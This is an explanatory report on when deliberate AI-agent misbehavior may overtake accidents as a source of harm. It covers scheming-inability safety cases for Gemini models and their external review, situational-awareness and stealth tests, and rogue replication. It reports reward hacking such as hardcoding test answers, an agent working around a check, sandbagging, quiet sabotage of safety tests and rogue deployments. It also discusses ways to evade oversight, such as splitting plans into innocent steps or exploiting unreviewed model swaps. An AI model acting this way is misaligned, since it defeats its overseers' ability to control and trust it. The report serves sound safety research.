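# The capabilities AI agents need for dangerous deliberate misbehavior, and forecasting when they arrive

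## Accidents, deliberate misbehavior and the point where one overtakes the other

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human input between steps. A language model by itself only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent runs commands, edits files, sends messages or spends money, and it reads the result of each action before it picks the next. A failing agent can therefore do harm directly, before anyone has a chance to step in, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

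AI agents can cause harm by accident or through deliberate misbehavior. An accident results from an agent's error or misunderstanding and serves no goal the agent is pursuing against the wishes of its overseers, the people who build, deploy and supervise it. An agent misbehaves deliberately when it selects actions because they serve some goal or shortcut, despite having information that its overseers would reject that goal or shortcut. The distinction matters for forecasting because more competent agents should make fewer errors on a given task but be better at carrying out a plan that nobody wanted. Deliberate misbehavior may therefore overtake accidents as a source of harm from AI agents, and the time when it does is the crossing point. Whether anyone can forecast the crossing point depends on which abilities a harmful plan requires and how fast agents are acquiring them.

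Misuse differs from deliberate misbehavior in that a person picks the harmful goal and the agent serves it, as when a criminal directs an agent to break into a network. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify risks by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in what they call misalignment, where the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. A mistake has no adversary. In their example, an agent that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns the line out. They add a fourth category, structural risks, for harm that arises among many parties with no single one at fault. Deliberate misbehavior is close to their misalignment but somewhat narrower, because their use of "knowingly" also covers instinctive biases that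 a model picked up in training.

Some cases, such as prompt injection, are hard to classify. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and send out its user's data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harms by the intent of the agent's operator, so it counts this one as unintentional. It fits better under misuse, because the attacker chose the harm. The operator's intent also doesn't help distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehavior, since either can happen when the operator means well.

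### Three invented cases

A company asks an agent to clear out old test data. Two databases have nearly the same name, and the agent deletes the one that holds customer orders. This is an accident, because everything the agent had read indicated that it was a test database. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lists a similar case, in which an agent with deletion access over-interprets an instruction, as an example of the risks specific to agents.

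Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that reads invoices. The instructions require it to work on any invoice, and a set of tests will score it. The agent cannot get a general program working, so it writes one that contains the expected test answers. This program gets a perfect score but cannot read invoices. This is deliberate misbehavior because the agent chose the act to raise the score, despite an instruction that ruled it out. Researchers call it reward hacking. It requires no malice or long-term goal, and the damage may be small.

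*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate alarming behavior in AI models, describes a task in which the language model Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's general math ability. Kimi often wrote the answers to the sample problems directly into its solution. It stopped when the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and they attributed the original behavior to poor judgment.

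In the last case, an agent is compiling a sales summary, and its instructions put a folder of personnel records off limits. One figure it needs appears only in that folder, so the agent copies the files into its own workspace, takes the figure and finishes on time. Even though the final goal was the user's own, this too is deliberate misbehavior, because the agent disregarded its written instructions in order to finish the task.

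Suppose further that the workspace turns out to be public and the records leak, which the agent did not intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, not to destroy the car, but few people would call the loss of the car an accident, because he set the fire on purpose. The leak likewise counts as a result of deliberate misbehavior, because the agent caused it through an act it had information its overseers would reject.

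### What "deliberate" requires

Two conditions have to hold. The agent must select the act for its effect, and it must have information that the act is unwanted.

For selection, Ward and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require access to the agent's mental states. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If the agent stops copying the personnel records once the missing sales figure is in a permitted folder, it had been copying them to get the figure. In the database case, the agent would still run the deletion even if the customer orders were guaranteed to vanish anyway, because it would still have test data to clear, so it didn't intend to lose the orders. The test also identifies intended intermediate steps. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being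 switched off before it has done so. The resistance counts as intended because the robot wouldn't resist if it could stay on without doing so.

The information condition is harder to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one attempt, again with Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs. Workarounds became rarer when there were fewer errors to fix, which is consistent with avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, the model never answered that the errors should stay, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding. The researchers then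 let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look, and it showed no sign of steering the review away from its own workaround. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they warned that the model might have recognized the test.

That last step requires more than the definition of deliberate misbehavior does, since Shah and colleagues expressly include harm that a system does not try to hide. (Pursuing an unwanted goal while hiding the goal or the pursuit from overseers is called scheming.) Concealment is good evidence that an agent has the relevant information, but its absence proves little. An agent could be excused if it lost track of the instruction during a long task. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, lists forgetting instructions as one ordinary explanation for a coding agent deleting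 files it was not asked to delete.

Deliberate misbehavior in this sense does not require consciousness. A chess program selects a move for its effect, and we can predict its next move without settling whether it has experiences. Bengio and colleagues define the abilities relevant to losing control of AI purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. An agent's own account does not settle whether its misbehavior was deliberate either. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged one model's conduct in a cybersecurity incident misaligned because the environment offered clear evidence that the setting was real, even though the model repeatedly described it as a simulation in its chain of thought.

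Research into why agents misbehave helps in choosing safeguards. The post on Kimi argues that a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused agent. But an agent that is subverting its overseers will look for a way past the filter.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, propensity is what it tends to attempt, and opportunity is what its permissions and oversight allow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also defines capability this way, counting whatever a system can do under ideal conditions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts the evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under the corresponding headings of means, motive and opportunity.

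Opportunity varies greatly between deployments. Bengio and colleagues consider the criticality of the systems an agent touches, the channels it can reach them through, and the actions it is authorized to take. An agent with access to cloud computing can do things that a customer service chatbot cannot, whatever the underlying model tends to attempt. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools built for agents, makes the same point about both mistakes and misalignment, since an agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot act on its own. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misbehaving agents, treats opportunity as dependent on an agent's capabilities as well as its setting, and a stronger agent may well find openings that a weaker one would miss.

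An accident needs only an opportunity and a mistake. The agent that destroyed the customer orders had permission to delete and drew one wrong inference, and a less capable agent would probably do the same thing more often. A harmful plan needs propensity, capability and opportunity together, and the capability has to last to the end of the plan, because one mistake can ruin it or alert the overseers. Shah and colleagues use this point to argue that moderate jumps in ability are tolerable, since the risks they care about most depend on complex plans, which require reliable performance. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes a rough formula from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which effective capability is about equal to total capability times the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. By that formula, a highly capable but incoherent agent is bad at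 carrying out harmful plans, though it still causes many accidents.

Bengio and colleagues found that, in laboratory tests up to early 2026, models that tried to undermine oversight typically failed in basic ways or were detected by researchers. But plenty of deliberate misbehavior takes almost no planning. A model can cheat on a coding test in one step, by writing the expected answers into its program, so simple shortcuts like this appear long before dangerous schemes do.

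### Expected harm per task

Multiplying how often something happens by what it costs gives its expected harm. For accidents that takes two numbers:

*expected accident harm per task = probability of an accident × average loss per accident*

Deliberate misbehavior needs one more, because an attempt can fail:

*expected deliberate harm per task = attempt rate × success rate × average loss per success*

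The attempt rate depends on how inclined an agent is to misbehave and how many opportunities it encounters. The success rate depends on how capable the agent is relative to the oversight it faces, and the loss depends largely on what the agent has permission to access. For simplicity, we assume failed attempts cause no loss.

In an example with invented figures, agents perform a million tasks. Accidents happen on 1 task in 1,000 and cost $1,000 each, for an expected loss of $1 million. The agents attempt something harmful on 1 task in 100,000, succeed in 1% of those attempts, and cause a loss of $10 million each time they succeed, so the expected loss from deliberate harm is also $1 million. If the agents improve so that accidents halve and the success rate rises to 10%, the expected loss from accidents falls to $500,000 and the expected loss from deliberate harm rises to $10 million.

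| Over one million tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Expected loss from accidents | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Deliberate attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Expected successes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected loss from deliberate acts | $1 million | $10 million |

Deliberate harm is now 20 times as large as accidental harm, although the agents attempt it no more often than before. Most of the change comes from a tenfold rise in how often those attempts succeed, since halving the accidents only doubled the ratio.

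The result is just as sensitive to the attempt rate. If better training cut attempts from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 2 million, the two kinds of harm would again be equal at $500,000. Forecasting when deliberate harm will overtake accidental harm therefore requires estimating both how capable agents will be and how often they will try to misbehave.

Experience may also be a poor guide to that harm. With ten independent attempts at a 1% success rate, the chance that none succeeds is about 90%. About nine companies in ten would therefore see a million dollars of accidents and no deliberate harm, even though the expected losses are equal. Even after the improvement, when the expected loss from deliberate harm is 20 times that from accidents, about a third of companies would complete their million tasks without a successful attempt.

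### More incidents, more harm, or worse disasters

Calling deliberate misbehavior the "larger source of harm" can mean that it causes more incidents than accidents do, more expected harm, or the worst single events. In the example, it overtakes accidents in expected harm as the agents improve. Accidents remain far more numerous, with 500 of them against ten attempts at deliberate misbehavior, of which one succeeds. If every accident costs exactly $1,000, the worst single event could already come from deliberate misbehavior at the start, because one successful attempt costs $10 million.

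Whether accidents or deliberate misbehavior rank as worse can also depend on whether we compare expected harm or the worst single event. The $1,000 is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Suppose there is also an accident that costs $20 million and happens once in 100 million tasks. It raises expected accident harm by only 20 cents a task. After the improvement, deliberate misbehavior still does far more expected harm than accidents, $10 a task against 70 cents, but the worst single event is an accident.

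Researchers who seem to disagree about where AI is heading sometimes mean different things by deliberate misbehavior overtaking accidents. *Scheming in the wild* considers incidents, and recommends tracking whether the share that looks strategic rather than mistaken rises as models improve. Shah and colleagues consider disasters severe enough to significantly harm humanity. They expect mistakes to cause these much less often than misuse or misalignment because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. This argument relies on an analogy, and assumes that people will take the same care with agents.

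Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict in *The Hot Mess of AI* that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. They give the example of an AI that runs a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They ran models from 2025 many times on the same questions and split the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted.

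However, bias does not correspond well to deliberate misbehavior, or variance to accidents. An agent that misreads dates the same way every time has a strong bias but no unwanted goal, while one that deliberately cheats on one run in ten adds to the variance. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a related objection, that the paper switches between a technical and an everyday sense of "incoherence", and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues note that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which largely prevents it from being used to study hidden goals. They also worry that if developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective, bias could come to dominate as the model grows more capable.

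Their measure also describes the make-up of errors but doesn't account for how much harm each one does. Most failures of advanced agents could be incoherent, as they predict, and Shah and colleagues could still be right that the most severe failures will not be mistakes.

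## Which abilities a deliberate harmful plan requires

If a harmful plan depends on an ability the agent lacks, the plan will fail. Researchers have therefore tried to list the abilities behind deliberate misbehavior, both to know what to test for and to argue that a model without them is safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an early list in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He was worried about systems with advanced capability (beating the best humans at tasks that confer power), agentic planning (making and carrying out plans toward an objective) and strategic awareness (understanding what gaining power would do for those plans). In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues published a longer list of dangerous capabilities for developers to test for, including deception, cyberattacks, long-range planning and situational awareness. An agent with situational awareness knows what it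 is, where it is running and how people oversee it, and can act on that knowledge.

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks some ability, works only if the harm requires that ability. For example, an agent that can copy files on its own doesn't need to persuade anyone to hand them over, so being unable to persuade people wouldn't stop it from getting them. A list of dangerous abilities doesn't show which ones a given plan could do without.

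### Scheming reasoning as a prerequisite

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could write one about scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

*P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will scheme)*

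Because the risk is a product of these factors, a developer can make it small by making any one of them small. If there is a 1% chance that a model can scheme, the risk is at most 1%, however bad the model's goals or weak its oversight. The developer could also argue that a scheming model would be too incompetent to do unacceptable damage even if nobody tried to stop it, or that safeguards would stop it. Balesni and colleagues call these three arguments, in order, scheming inability, harm inability and harm control. They give the middle factor, propensity, only a supporting role because researchers don't agree on how to show that a capable model won't scheme.

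The case for scheming inability depends on an ability that Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning, which they consider a prerequisite for all harmful behavior from scheming models. Given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, the model must be able to realize that someone with opposing goals can affect its success through oversight. It must also be able to work out a response and carry it out, by playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals.

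Not all deliberate misbehavior requires scheming reasoning. The agent that copied the personnel records had to know they were off limits, but it didn't need to think about its overseers. Evidence that a model can't do scheming reasoning therefore doesn't rule out simpler rule-breaking.

Balesni and colleagues grade scheming reasoning by how easy it is to detect. Visible reasoning appears in the model's outputs, where a person or another AI system can easily spot it. Obfuscated reasoning also appears in the outputs, but in a disguised form that a monitor could miss. Hidden reasoning requires no intermediate output that people can see, because it happens inside the network or in a scratchpad that nobody monitors. The grade therefore depends partly on the setting, since scheming that is visible at a company that reads the model's chain of thought could be hidden at one that doesn't.

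These grades affect how far a developer can trust its own tests, because a model might deliberately underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can only scheme visibly, the developer can look for sandbagging in its written reasoning. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought such monitoring would be much harder to rely on if the model obfuscated its reasoning, and impossible if the model hid it.

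They also acknowledge an exception to their prerequisite. Someone could train a model to plant security flaws under certain conditions, and the model might then do so even though it could never have devised the plan itself, because the person supplied the reasoning. They don't count this as scheming, but they think a full safety case should cover it.

To argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, evaluators map the abilities the harm requires and how those abilities depend on each other. They then write and run tasks that test each ability, and combine the results into a probability that the model could cause the harm. Along with familiar dangers such as cyberattacks, Balesni and colleagues would include sabotage of AI systems, sabotage of AI research, and the ability to persuade powerful people to take extreme actions. The map has to be complete, because a model that fails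 every test could still cause harm in a way nobody thought of, but there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that nothing is missing.

### Google DeepMind's argument, premise by premise

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. A team of outside reviewers later took the argument apart. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a structure that comes down to this:

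1. To cause severe harm through scheming, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model does not have both.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. The argument is that severe harm through scheming requires both sufficient stealth and sufficient situational awareness, that the model does not have both, and that it therefore will not cause such harm. This argument is logically valid, and the developer can make it by showing that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The developer does not have to show that the model's goals are good.

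The requirement for top human-level stealth is based on comparing AI agents with employees. Oversight has historically kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for. If AI agents face comparable oversight and resemble people in the ways that make oversight effective, only an agent that matches the most skilled people at avoiding notice could do severe harm.

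Google DeepMind appealed to expert consensus to argue that scheming requires situational awareness. It divided this ability into knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to pursue an objective, and seeking new information about the present deployment. It ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that the model lacked the combination of the two. The tests are stand-ins for real scheming, so the argument also depends on whether a model that fails them would be unable to scheme successfully in deployment.

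### What the reviewers objected to

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week reviewing the argument for three months. They used methods from industries such as aviation and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers took it to mean a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

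Their main counterexamples concern the comparison with employees. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases a change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone having to hide anything.

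These examples are weaker evidence about scheming than they look, because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. People who make honest mistakes have nothing to conceal, so their mistakes reveal little about how much stealth a saboteur would need. But the CrowdStrike outage does show that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that does enormous damage. A saboteur would only have to make one such change look routine, which may take far less than top human-level stealth. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorized positions. That case is a closer match because the deceit was deliberate. But the trader did rely on concealment, so the case is better evidence against the level of stealth that Google DeepMind required than against the need for any stealth.

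AI agents are also harder to oversee than employees. They can act faster than people can respond, produce more work than people can review, and run as many copies that share the same flaws. An agent with superhuman coding skill might get away with something harmful in plain sight because no reviewer understands it. Google DeepMind had listed several of these problems.

Severe harm may also be possible without situational awareness. The external reviewers point out that the deployment can supply information the model would otherwise have to work out. A prompt may describe the company's systems, a memory store may carry facts from one session to the next, and an administrator may give the agent an account with far too much access. One of the papers Google DeepMind cited for the importance of situational awareness also discusses failures that don't require it, including reward hacking.

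Some of the reviewers' scenarios are accidents. In one, a coding agent changes a configuration, a colleague approves the change, and the new settings bring down cloud services for hospitals and airlines. The agent need not intend the outage. This counts against Google DeepMind's overall claim as worded, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because the claim doesn't mention scheming. The scenario doesn't show that an agent could carry out a harmful plan without knowing its situation. To misbehave deliberately, an agent needs information that its overseers would object, but a line in its instructions can provide that.

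The reviewers also want Google DeepMind to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, whereas the original argument required it to lack only one. They suggest that a stealthy model without situational awareness could find the information it needs in its prompt, and that a situationally aware model without stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. If both abilities are necessary, showing that one is absent is enough, but these examples cast doubt on whether both are necessary.

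They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in deployment. Google DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the memory, tools and accumulated context of a working agent. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests also followed the same pattern, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file.

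### Why the argument expires

Even a sound inability argument applies only to a particular model at a particular time. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months. The external reviewers thought this was too informal, because no measurement would show that the case had stopped holding.

The reviewers worry that developers build the relevant abilities on purpose. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, because the agent can work out what tools it has and what is blocking its progress. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception on the ability to model what other people believe, which helps even an ordinary chatbot. So between safety tests, developers are working to improve abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers want a safety case to state what observations would invalidate it, and to require a new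 assessment when the model, its tools or its deployment changes.

A sufficiently stealthy model could defeat the tests for stealth. A developer that relied on those tests would have to stop using them before models became that stealthy, and might not know when that would happen.

Google DeepMind clarified its overall claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that it had deliberately made the claim broad, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In its original paper, Google DeepMind had conceded that the weaknesses it listed were important but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

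A later paper by some of the same people, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), tried to apply the argument to an imagined company called RobotCorp. The company's robots work alongside people, and its managers want a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' code. RobotCorp could not simply adopt Google DeepMind's safety case, because it would consider a loss of more than $10 million or a single death unacceptable, which is far stricter than the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The case also relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get.

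The RobotCorp team therefore supported its safety case with the inability argument, physical limits on what the robots can do, and several checks on the agent's code. It then recommended dropping the inability argument from future versions. Many objections that would defeat the inability argument on its own matter less when the case relies mainly on other safeguards. The safety case was unfinished and written for an invented company, and the team had not yet gathered evidence that the new safeguards would work. But Barrett and colleagues also expect inability arguments in general to stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

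They add that Google DeepMind's case assumed a certain quality of oversight, so it was partly an argument about control as well as inability. Depending on the oversight, the same model might have too little stealth to cause harm at one company but enough at another, and the date when its stealth becomes sufficient would also differ.

### Necessary and substitutable abilities

An ability is necessary for a harm if the harm can't happen without it. A set of abilities is sufficient if an agent that has them could cause the harm, given the inclination and the opportunity. Something else can substitute for an ability if the plan still works with the substitute in its place.

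A harmful plan that requires several abilities becomes feasible only when agents have acquired all of them. Suppose agents acquire enough situational awareness for some plan in year 1, enough planning ability in year 2 and enough stealth in year 5. If the plan needs all three, it becomes feasible in year 5. Faster progress in planning would not change that date, because agents would still lack enough stealth until then.

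If some companies barely monitor their agents, the plan doesn't need stealth there, so it becomes feasible in year 2. If many copies working together could also make up for poor planning, it becomes feasible in year 1.

| Route to the same harm | Abilities needed | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | Situational awareness, planning, stealth | Year 5 |
| Weak oversight | Situational awareness, planning | Year 2 |
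| Weak oversight and many copies | Situational awareness | Year 1 |

Each route opens when its last ability arrives, and the harm becomes feasible when the first route opens:

*date of the harm = earliest, over all routes, of the latest arrival date on that route*

Not every substitute brings the date forward. If a helpful prompt replaced situational awareness under strong oversight, the plan would still be impossible until year 5, when agents acquire stealth. Discovering a new route can never make the date later, so a forecast that overlooks some routes will tend to be too late unless another error offsets this.

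The dates are also less precise than they appear in the table. The external reviewers noted that Google DeepMind treats scheming ability as all-or-nothing in its case, although a model could have it in part. A model with partial ability has a low chance of carrying out a plan, so a forecaster has to decide what chance is high enough to count. The date also only marks when agents could cause the harm, and whether they try depends on their propensity.

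Weak oversight is the most obvious substitute for stealth. According to the reviewers, the volume of AI-written code could make reliable monitoring nearly impossible. An agent could also partly conceal a harmful plan by dividing it into steps that each look innocent, or need less stealth because it finishes before anyone responds.

A company may give each copy of an agent access to only a small part of its network, but the reviewers warn that all the copies together could have close to an administrator's access. That would require the copies to communicate, and the reviewers were unsure whether they could.

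Whether many copies can substitute for skill depends on what happens when they fail. An agent with a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But if each failure has a 10% chance of alerting overseers, who then shut everything down, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9.9% chance of causing a shutdown. The chance of succeeding before a shutdown is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent.

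An AI system can therefore make up for limited skill with repeated attempts only where failures go unnoticed. Balesni and colleagues expect that overseers will catch most failed attempts to get around safeguards, which would keep an AI system from learning by trial and error. They note an exception for safeguards that respond to suspicious behavior by temporarily swapping in a weaker, more trusted model. If nobody checks why the swap happened, many failed attempts could go unnoticed.

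### How the list changes with the harm

The abilities an agent needs also depend on what it is trying to do. The table gives a rough comparison of three harms, assuming that the agent acts deliberately. The easiest is a small act of sabotage. The next is a rogue deployment lasting a few hours or days, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The hardest is an operation that keeps itself going while people try to shut it down.

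| | Small act of sabotage | Short-lived rogue deployment | Self-sustaining operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Enough to pick a target | Enough to find somewhere to run | Enough to track people's efforts to stop it |
| Planning | A few steps | Hours or days of work | Open-ended, with changing obstacles |
| Stealth | Little, if review is weak | Until the work is done | Indefinite, or a way to survive discovery |
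| Resources | Access it already has | Borrowed or stolen computing power | Its own continuing supply |

The external reviewers describe a form of sabotage in which a misaligned coding agent slightly weakens a company's safety tests or monitoring during its routine work, and a more capable model exploits the weakness months later. They think the first agent would need coding skill and probably situational awareness, but generally not stealth, and that none of these abilities would have to reach top human level if people had stopped looking closely at each change. They rated the plausibility of this kind of sabotage as low to moderate, and rising. It demands little of the first agent, but one weakened test does no damage by itself. Severe harm also requires that nobody fixes the test in the meantime and that a later model is both able and inclined to exploit it.

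A rogue deployment requires more of the agent. In another of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher sets up a test environment and mistakenly gives the agent a privileged account and open internet access. The agent gathers credentials and establishes itself outside the company's oversight. The reviewers list cybersecurity skill and long-range planning as necessary, and situational awareness and stealth as merely helpful. They seem right about stealth, because the researcher's mistake has already removed much of the oversight. Their rating of situational awareness is less convincing, because an agent that sets out to leave its overseers' control has to know that it has overseers and roughly how far their control extends. The researcher's mistake would make this easier to find out, but the agent would still need to know it.

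An agent that wants only to finish one task can still succeed if people discover it afterward. A longer operation has to avoid discovery for longer or survive it. If overseers have a 1% chance of noticing a rogue deployment on any given day, the deployment has a 93% chance of going unnoticed for a week but less than a 3% chance of going unnoticed for a year. An agent that wants to keep running for a year must therefore be much stealthier or be able to survive attempts to shut it down.

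METR calls this last kind of harm rogue replication, meaning that AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to run independently of humans, and can keep people from shutting them down. A system with only some of these abilities would not last. For example, if it could steal computing power but not replace it, it would stop running when the owner cut off its access.

METR considered rogue replication when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It thought an agent trying to avoid law enforcement and fraud prevention teams would need significant robustness and reliability, in operations much more complex than METR's test tasks. Agents also tended to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some could solve coding problems that take a person an hour but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that agents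 on the current trend were unlikely to be capable of rogue replication in the following six months.

That is also an inability argument, but it avoids some of the problems with Google DeepMind's. METR extrapolated its measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete, and limited its conclusion to six months. It also warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend sooner. The six months ended in spring 2026, so the conclusion doesn't cover newer models.

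The argument also depends on the harm METR chose. METR treated rogue replication and a more than tenfold speedup of AI research as the main precursors of an AI takeover, and considered the overall risk low if agents could do neither. But it acknowledged that agents might still contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at AI developers or other institutions that rely heavily on agents. It excluded general sabotage of AI developers from the assessment, partly because it had trouble deciding which kinds to include.

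## Situational awareness

Every route to harm in the table of invented dates above required situational awareness. If agents already have enough of it, the date for each route depends on the other capabilities it requires, such as planning and stealth. It is hard to establish how much they have, partly because a model with good situational awareness may be able to tell when it is being tested.

### Three parts of the ability

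Google DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts. This distinguishes an agent that knows a lot about language models but never uses that knowledge from one that uses what it knows but never looks for more.

The first part is knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them. Researchers can test this by asking models questions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), which tests whether models can report facts about themselves, such as their training data, and recognize text they wrote.

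The second part is relating these facts to an objective. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) explain the difficulty with an analogy in *Taken out of context*. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how developers test models like it but not benefit until it connects that knowledge to itself.

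Their experiment tested one component of this skill. They trained models on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. Other training documents said that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To pass, a model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning, although the question mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. GPT-3 failed when its training data repeated only one wording of each description. After training on 300 paraphrases of each, it could act on a single fact and had partial success at combining two. Larger models did better. But the facts were about invented chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would apply such knowledge to itself.

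The third part is actively seeking information about the present deployment and its oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a task called Max Tokens, in which an agent's settings sharply limit how much it can write at a time, but its assignment requires a longer output. The agent has to notice the limit and change its own settings. In another task, the agent works in customer support and could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. Google DeepMind classes this second task as a test of stealth, but to get the best score, the agent also has to work out how the checks operate.

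### What the tests have found

Early tests of situational awareness were informal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it as a skill that ranges from basic to advanced, and reports that asking models about their architecture and training had given inconclusive results. When one user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its web address, it made up code that called a large language model much like itself.

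The Situational Awareness Dataset made testing for situational awareness systematic, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some test whether a model can tell which stage of development or deployment it is in. The dataset mostly measures whether a model answers questions and follows instructions correctly, so an agent that did well on it might still not look for its own settings unprompted when they interfered with its task.

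Google DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tasks are closer to the work of an agent. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, given 50 attempts at each task, had solved three of them and one of four stealth tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the awareness tasks, but it did about the same overall and in many cases scored lower.

Google DeepMind relied on these results when it responded to outside evaluators, who had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It said that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model had too little stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* traces the claim that severe harm requires "basic" situational awareness to its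 sources, and finds that they show only that the ability comes in degrees and matters for safety. A score of three out of eleven can't show that a model has too little situational awareness to cause severe harm if nobody knows how much is required.

Less is publicly known about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the model, notes that Google gave only a quick summary of the tests, and that the model reached no alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't already reached.

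In 2025, Google DeepMind had a "critical" level for models whose situational awareness and stealth were strong enough that it could not rule out the models significantly undermining human control. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps nearly the same definition but makes this a "tracked" level, a new category for significant risks that may appear before severe ones. Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risks of models that reach the level, including risks from their use inside Google, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It now describes the level as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin to arise, which seems more realistic than treating it as the last barrier before severe harm.

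### Telling tests from real use

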